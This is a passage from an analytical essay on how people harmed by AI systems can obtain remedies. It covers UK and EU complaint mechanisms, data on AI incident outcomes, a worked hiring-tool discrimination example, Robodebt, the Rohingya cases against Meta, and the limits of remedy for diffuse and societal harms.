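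Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 UK regulators have a remit relating to AI. A rejected applicant might approach the Information Commissioner's Office about her data or the Equality and Human Rights Commission about discrimination, but neither can award her compensation.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes in its own summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that AI endangers the right to an effective remedy because people know too little about how organisations use AI in decisions and have too few effective ways to challenge those decisions. Rijo (2026) adds in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that someone who never learns that a machine was involved can hardly complain or get compensation.

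The committee wants a law that obliges organisations to state when they use AI systems with significant effects on people. It also wants a single statutory regulator that would receive concerns about AI and could punish wrongdoing. This would make it much easier to find the right place to complain, but the regulator would not get people compensation unless Parliament gave it that power too. The committee also warns that having a human in the process does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement, which matters for any procedure that offers human review as its main remedy.

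The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond. It had not done so by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), addressed to the Prime Minister by human rights and technology organisations and experts.

The EU has already legislated, but the Working Group describes the complaint rights in its AI Act incompletely. It mentions complaints to the European AI Office about upstream providers, and criticises the Act for not providing for the representation of individuals or for complaints by public interest organisations. The Act's own provisions differ from that account:

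| Provision | Who can use it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act | A complaint to the national market surveillance authority |
| Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a deployer's decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
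| Article 89 | Downstream providers, which build general-purpose models into their own systems | A complaint to the AI Office about the model's provider |
| Article 110 | Bodies with official approval to act for consumers | Representative actions under an existing EU directive |

The hiring tool's vendor thus has a right to complain to the AI Office, but the applicant does not. She can complain to a national authority instead, as can a public interest organisation acting in its own name. As the Working Group rightly notes, the Act has no general rule allowing an organisation to represent an individual complainant. Article 110 provides for representation only of consumers, and a job applicant is probably not one.

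Under Article 85, the authority has to take her complaint into account when it supervises the market, but it does not have to repair her loss. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, argue that AI regulation concentrates on preventing harm and needs redress mechanisms as well. The AI Act, too, concentrates largely on prevention.

The timetable limits these rights further. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 85 and 86 apply from 2 August 2026, along with most rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit to December 2027 at the latest. With that delay, people could complain about infringements before companies had to follow many of the rules that matter most to complainants.

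### How often recorded incidents led to a remedy

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after 1,060 AI incidents. These were all the complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection maintained by volunteers. The researchers derived ten kinds of response from 200 incidents that had led to more than public statements. They then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to identify these responses in each entry and its linked articles. On a sample of 200 incidents, the model matched human coders 87% of the time on the response and 79% on who had taken part.

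| Goal of the response | What counts towards it | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Public outcry, or a statement by the party responsible | 54% |
| Attribution | An investigation or a lawsuit | 47% |
| Remedy | Punishment or compensation | 15% |
| Reform | A redesign, removal of content or products, a shutdown, or a new law or policy | 28% |

The acknowledgement figure is too high because the statements it counts include denials and justifications. Compensation followed in only 65 incidents, or 6%. The reform figure also overstates systemic change, because it includes 121 incidents in which somebody removed content or recalled a product, which may stop one harm without changing how the system works. Without those removals and recalls, the share would be at most about 22%. Laws or policies changed in 7% of incidents, and companies discontinued a product or feature in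 4%.

Regulators and other government bodies were involved in 101 of the 114 incidents that led to punishment, which suggests that companies seldom face a penalty unless the state acts. More than one stakeholder group took part in the same action in only 29% of incidents, so the bodies in B-Tech's "remedy ecosystem" appear to work mostly separately.

Xiao and colleagues counted incidents, not complaints, so their 6% is not a success rate for complaint procedures. Their data come mainly from public sources such as news reports, which miss less visible harms and private settlements. The rate for all AI harms could be higher, because companies may compensate people quietly, or lower, because most victims cannot put as much pressure on a company as publicity does.

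### The company as its own judge

Critics object that company procedures leave the company to decide complaints against itself. OHCHR accepts that a company acting as "judge and jury" can damage a mechanism's legitimacy, which is partly why Principle 31 includes engagement and dialogue. OHCHR recommends mediation and joint problem-solving, with referral to an independent third party where a case needs a ruling.

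These safeguards are likely to work better for isolated mistakes than for faults in the system. If the supermarket chain misread one application, correcting the mistake takes an hour of a recruiter's time. If it admits that the tool disadvantages women, thousands of others may have a claim, and the admission could become evidence in court. The chain therefore has a reason to settle with the applicant and leave the tool unchanged. An outside reviewer would help only if they had the power to examine the tool as well as her application.

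The main reply to the critics is that a company's complaint procedure can work faster than a court. A company can reconsider an applicant while the job is still open, which a court can rarely do, and it can address unfairness that no law covers. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should not use their procedures to block access to courts, so the applicant should not have to choose between the two. If the company leaves that access open, even a biased procedure gives her a chance she would not otherwise have.

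Companies can restrict access to courts by contract. Outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, OpenAI's December 2024 terms required binding arbitration for most disputes and ruled out class actions, although users had 30 days to opt out of arbitration. A slow complaint procedure can also restrict access, because the deadline for a discrimination claim is often only a few months and may keep running while the company considers the complaint. The company should therefore warn the person complaining about the deadline and decide well before it.

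## Whether the scheme can reach harm spread over many people

Diffuse harm affects many people, often only slightly or with some probability for each, and several organisations usually contribute to it. Often nobody complains about such harm, and a complaint procedure can then do little, even if it meets all eight criteria in Principle 31.

### Small harms, group harms and societal harms

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm from AI. Individual harm affects an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group, who may not know one another. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, and goes beyond the sum of individual losses. A single system can cause all three. If the police use face recognition that works badly on dark skin, a man they wrongly stop suffers individual harm, and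 people of colour suffer collective harm. There is also societal harm, because everyone, whatever their skin colour, has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally.

Individual harm becomes diffuse when it is small and widespread. Suppose an app infers the health problems of two million users and sells the results to advertisers. Each user loses some privacy, but few would go to court. The supermarket's hiring tool harms a group, women with career gaps. Societal harm may not violate any identifiable person's rights, for instance if AI-generated fake news becomes so common that voters stop believing true reports too.

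### The argument that Pillar III fits badly

The case against Pillar III runs as follows:

1. Remedy usually starts with a complaint by someone who has suffered harm.
2. People affected by diffuse harm often do not know about it, cannot show their own loss and cannot name the company responsible.
3. Most diffuse harm therefore goes unremedied.

Smuha describes three obstacles that support this argument. People may not notice the harm or be able to prove what caused it, because AI systems are opaque (the "knowledge gap problem"). They may notice it but find it too small to be worth challenging (the "threshold problem"). Or they may have consented to the practice in return for a personal benefit, although it also harms others who never consented (the "egocentrism problem"). She adds that societal harm often appears only after a long time, and only because many organisations did the same thing.

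Most of Pillar III depends on someone making a complaint, but not all of it. Under Principle 22, a company that discovers it has caused harm should provide a remedy whether or not anyone has complained. The commentary to Principle 25 expects states to investigate, punish and redress abuse, and many regulators can investigate without a complaint. The Principles' definition of a grievance also includes a group's sense of injustice, so one member need not bring the whole complaint alone.

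Public authorities can sometimes act on widespread harm without waiting for each victim to sue, as US states did in recent cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit in which 29 states argued that it had designed products that addicted young people. *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and to limit how long and how late children can use its platforms. AFP's *Meta ordered to pay US state $567 mn to abate 'public nuisance'* (2026) reports that a separate order requires Meta to pay New Mexico $567 million to abate a "public nuisance", on top of $375 million in damages. These cases concerned the design of social media more broadly than AI, and a payment to a state does not necessarily reach the children.

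Legislators can partly solve people's lack of knowledge by requiring employers to tell applicants about scoring software and public bodies to register the systems they use. Statistics can then reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see. Pi and Proctor give the example of iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each rejection looked ordinary by itself, but one applicant became suspicious after she reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then sued on behalf of the group, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

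Registers and notices don't give anyone a remedy by themselves, however. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, analysed 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but the same document creates no enforceable right, so a person who isn't notified has no claim under it. The researchers also cite earlier work on New York City's bias audit rules, which left the repair of any harm the audits found to other mechanisms.

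How much diffuse harm goes unremedied also depends on what counts as a remedy. If only compensation counts, much of it probably goes unremedied. But an injunction or a guarantee of non-repetition can change an AI system for everyone without requiring a list of victims.

### What the hiring tool's victims could prove

Individual claims can fail even when the harm is obvious, as invented figures for the hiring tool show. Suppose 4,000 women with career gaps apply to the supermarket chain, which shortlists 21% of them but 30% of comparable applicants without gaps. That puts 840 of the women on the shortlist, when 1,200 would have made it without the bias, so the group loses 360 places.

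The chain rejects 3,160 of the women, and 2,800 of those would have failed anyway. If nothing else distinguishes them, the probability that a particular rejected woman lost a place because of the tool is

360 ÷ 3,160 ≈ 11%.

A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, meaning a probability above 50%. Each of the 3,160 women could sue for her lost place and lose, because the chance that she is one of the 360 whose loss the defendant caused is only about 11%. The loss to the group is clear, however. With 4,000 applicants, chance alone would rarely move a 30% rate by more than about 1.5 percentage points, and here the gap is nine.

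Discrimination law can be more generous than this calculation suggests. In Germany, for example, a job applicant who suffered discrimination can receive up to three months' pay even if she would not have got the job anyway. She still has to establish the discrimination, though the rules on the burden of proof may make this easier.

To compare the remedies, suppose a lost place on the shortlist is worth €1,000, so the group's total loss is €360,000:

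| Remedy | What the women receive | What the chain pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, each woman must prove her loss | Nothing | Nothing | The 360 women who lost a place go without |
| Individual, the chain must disprove each loss and cannot | €1,000 each | €3.16 million | The chain pays almost nine times the loss |
| Proportional, by probability of loss | About €114 each | About €360,000 | The 360 get 11% of their loss, while 2,800 women receive money for places they would not have got |
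| Collective | A corrected tool and a fresh review of all 3,160 applications | The cost of the correction and the reviews | The jobs may already have gone |

The proportional remedy gives the chain the right financial incentive, because the chain pays for the harm it did and no more. It works less well for the women, because the payments go to the wrong people in the wrong amounts. A collective remedy does more for future applicants, and the chain could combine it with proportional payments to women whose jobs have gone.

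The 11% figure also depends on having so little information about each woman. Good records can turn a diffuse harm into a set of individual claims. If the chain kept the applications, scores and cut-offs, the vendor could correct the tool, rescore all 3,160 applications and see who would now pass. Different corrections might favour somewhat different women, so some cases would remain uncertain. But many women who scored far below the cut-off could be ruled out, and the probability for those just below it would rise, perhaps above 50%.

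### Robodebt: the records identified the victims

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of harm spread over many people on a national scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government calculated welfare debts automatically by spreading people's annual income from tax records across the year. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have earned money while on benefits. According to The Conversation, the method was unlawful and the debts were wrong. According to SBS, the scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people, and some went hungry or died by suicide.

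Robodebt was a government's fixed formula, not a company's AI, so it does not test the Guiding Principles' rules for companies. It does show what redress for mass harm takes: the government had a record of every debt, the amounts were specific, and there was one obvious defendant.

A class action began in November 2019. A year later, the government agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and to pay another A$112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest. The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry, reported in 2023 and uncovered information not reflected in the first settlement. The class action's lawyers then appealed against that settlement. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026. Including legal and administrative costs, it is worth up to A$548.5 million,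 according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025).

About 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, so it averages at most A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says registrants can choose a fixed payment, expected between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments expected from mid-2028. This choice is a sensible compromise for mass harm because it lets people with ordinary losses avoid a long procedure and still gives those with worse losses a chance to prove them.

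Even with government records, the remedy was slow and incomplete. Some victims will have waited more than a decade. The agency sent notices to eligible people by post, email, text message or online inbox, but anyone who missed the final registration deadline in May 2026 gets nothing from the new sum.

### The Rohingya and Meta

Rohingya refugees have had much less success against Meta. In 2017, Myanmar's security forces drove about 750,000 people from this mostly Muslim minority into Bangladesh. Amnesty International's *The social atrocity* (2022) concluded that Meta's algorithms had promoted content that incited violence and hatred against them. Individual losses were enormous, but their causes were diffuse. Many users wrote the posts, Facebook's algorithm spread them, and soldiers and civilians carried out the attacks. A refugee would struggle to show that a particular recommendation led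 to the burning of her village.

The Rohingya have tried several routes:

| Route | What they sought | Response or position |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request to Meta, from 2020 | US$1 million for education in the refugee camps | Meta refused in February 2021, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy |
| Complaint under the OECD guidelines, December 2021 | A remedy through Ireland's National Contact Point | Ireland transferred it to the US contact point in 2022; no outcome is known |
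| US class action, December 2021 | At least $150 billion | An appeal court upheld the dismissal in April 2026 |
| Complaint to the US securities regulator, January 2025 | An investigation into whether Meta misled shareholders | No outcome is known |

Rohingya claimants also began legal action in the UK in December 2021. OECD Watch, which tracks complaints under the OECD guidelines, lists 16 complainants in the contact point case and gives its status only as "Filed". A Rohingya activist, Maung Sawyeddollah, made the securities complaint with support from the Open Society Justice Initiative (2025). That complaint might lead to a penalty for misleading investors, but the penalty would not compensate the refugees.

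Meta treated the Rohingya refugees' education request as a request for charity rather than a claim for remedy. In 2018 the company acknowledged that it had not done enough to prevent people from using Facebook to incite violence in Myanmar. There is a strong argument that Meta contributed to the harm through its design choices and poor moderation, and so should help repair it under Principle 22 of the Guiding Principles. A school project would be a practical collective remedy, because nobody would have to prove which post led to which attack. But the refugees cannot enforce Principle 22, and Amnesty International's *Seven years later, the Rohingya people are still suffering* (2024) describes how they turned to the OECD procedure after Meta refused.

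The US action failed because of Section 230, a federal law that protects online companies from claims that treat them as publishers of other people's content. The claimants argued that Facebook was a defective product because it rewarded and amplified hateful posts. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that under its precedents, matching users with content counts as publishing. It did not decide whether Facebook had contributed to the violence. All three judges criticised those precedents in separate opinions, and two urged the full court to reconsider how far Section 230's protection extends to recommendations.

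The claimants asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The Ninth Circuit still cited the April ruling as authority in November, when it decided a sex-trafficking case, *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026). In that case, it let the claimant pursue an argument that Meta had failed to provide an adequate way to report trafficking. The Rohingya had similarly alleged that people could post in Burmese but report posts only in English. The court found that they had forfeited the argument by not developing it on appeal. For future claimants, a defective complaint channel may be easier to challenge in a US court than a harmful algorithm.

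On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya (van den Berg and Deutsch, 2026, *Top UN court finds Myanmar committed genocide against Muslim Rohingya*). The court also ordered reparations, but Moffett (2026) cautions in *Repairing a Genocide* that the judgment does not guarantee meaningful redress. The ruling does not address Meta's responsibility.

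A lawsuit in Kenya may test the link between an algorithm and violence more directly. Abrham Meareg says that before attackers shot and killed his father in Ethiopia in 2021, Facebook promoted posts that called for the murder and included his father's photograph and home address. Kenya's High Court has allowed the case to proceed. It is easier to connect posts about a named man to his death than to connect years of hatred against a whole people to a single attack.

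### What OHCHR and researchers propose

OHCHR explicitly addressed diffuse harm in a report published on 18 June 2026. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report covers "group-based, systemic, and cumulative harms", including structural discrimination, surveillance that discourages people from exercising collective rights, and automated decisions that make errors harder to detect. OHCHR wants states to look for such harms throughout an AI system's life, paying particular attention to historically marginalised communities. It says states should not use a system if they cannot effectively reduce its serious risks.

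This would help because a regulator that checks results across a whole population need not wait for a complaint. CADE adds that OHCHR recommends public registers, published impact assessments, and supervisors who can investigate companies and demand independent audits in higher-risk settings. In the hiring example, such a supervisor could compare the 21% with the 30% before any applicant suspected a problem.

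OHCHR also asks states to remove legal barriers to justice, such as excessive trade-secret claims. Secrecy especially damages claims about group harm, because an applicant who learns only her own score cannot compare shortlisting rates. A court could protect genuine secrets by letting an independent expert examine the tool and the scores confidentially. But the recommendations do not bind states, and most of them are meant to find and prevent harm.

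Pi and Proctor focus more on the victims. They would give people a legal right to be told they can contest an AI decision, and clear guidance on where to complain and what remedies are available. They discuss an AI ombudsman, an idea from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The ombudsman would help resolve complaints and tell regulators which harms people report. They also favour representative actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of a group, and collective mediation or arbitration.

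These proposals address the threshold problem well, since a group can share the cost of lawyers and experts. They are weaker on the knowledge gap, because people must opt in to the collective mediation that Pi and Proctor describe, and those who never learn of the harm would still miss out. A regulator that can order a company to trace and pay everyone affected would reach these people too, provided the company has kept the records.

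### Harm that violates nobody's right

If states adopted all these measures, Pillar III could reach many small individual harms and much group harm. It would still not reach societal harm that violates no identifiable person's right, because the Guiding Principles concern companies' effects on internationally recognised human rights. Suppose thousands of companies lawfully publish AI-written articles and reviews, and people gradually lose the ability to tell which sources deserve trust. This would make public debate worse without any company necessarily violating anyone's rights, and a court would have no earlier position to which it could restore a particular reader.

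*Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, finds a similar gap in EU regulation. The rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and do not cover the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society.

Human rights law can cover some harm spread over many people. Some damage to democracy also violates established rights, such as the right to vote, and Smuha points out that most human rights have a societal dimension. In the 2019 *Urgenda* case, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on human rights to order the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions. But Smuha notes that claimants in such cases typically still have to show individual harm.

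Smuha looks to environmental law, which lets people protect a shared interest without proving a personal loss. Applied to AI, this would mean public impact assessments that anyone can comment on, an agency that monitors effects on society, and a right to challenge public decisions that ignored these procedures. A citizen could then take a ministry to court for failing to assess an AI system, even if the system had not harmed her. But the right would apply to decisions by public authorities, so it would not by itself let her challenge the thousands of companies that lawfully publish AI-written articles.
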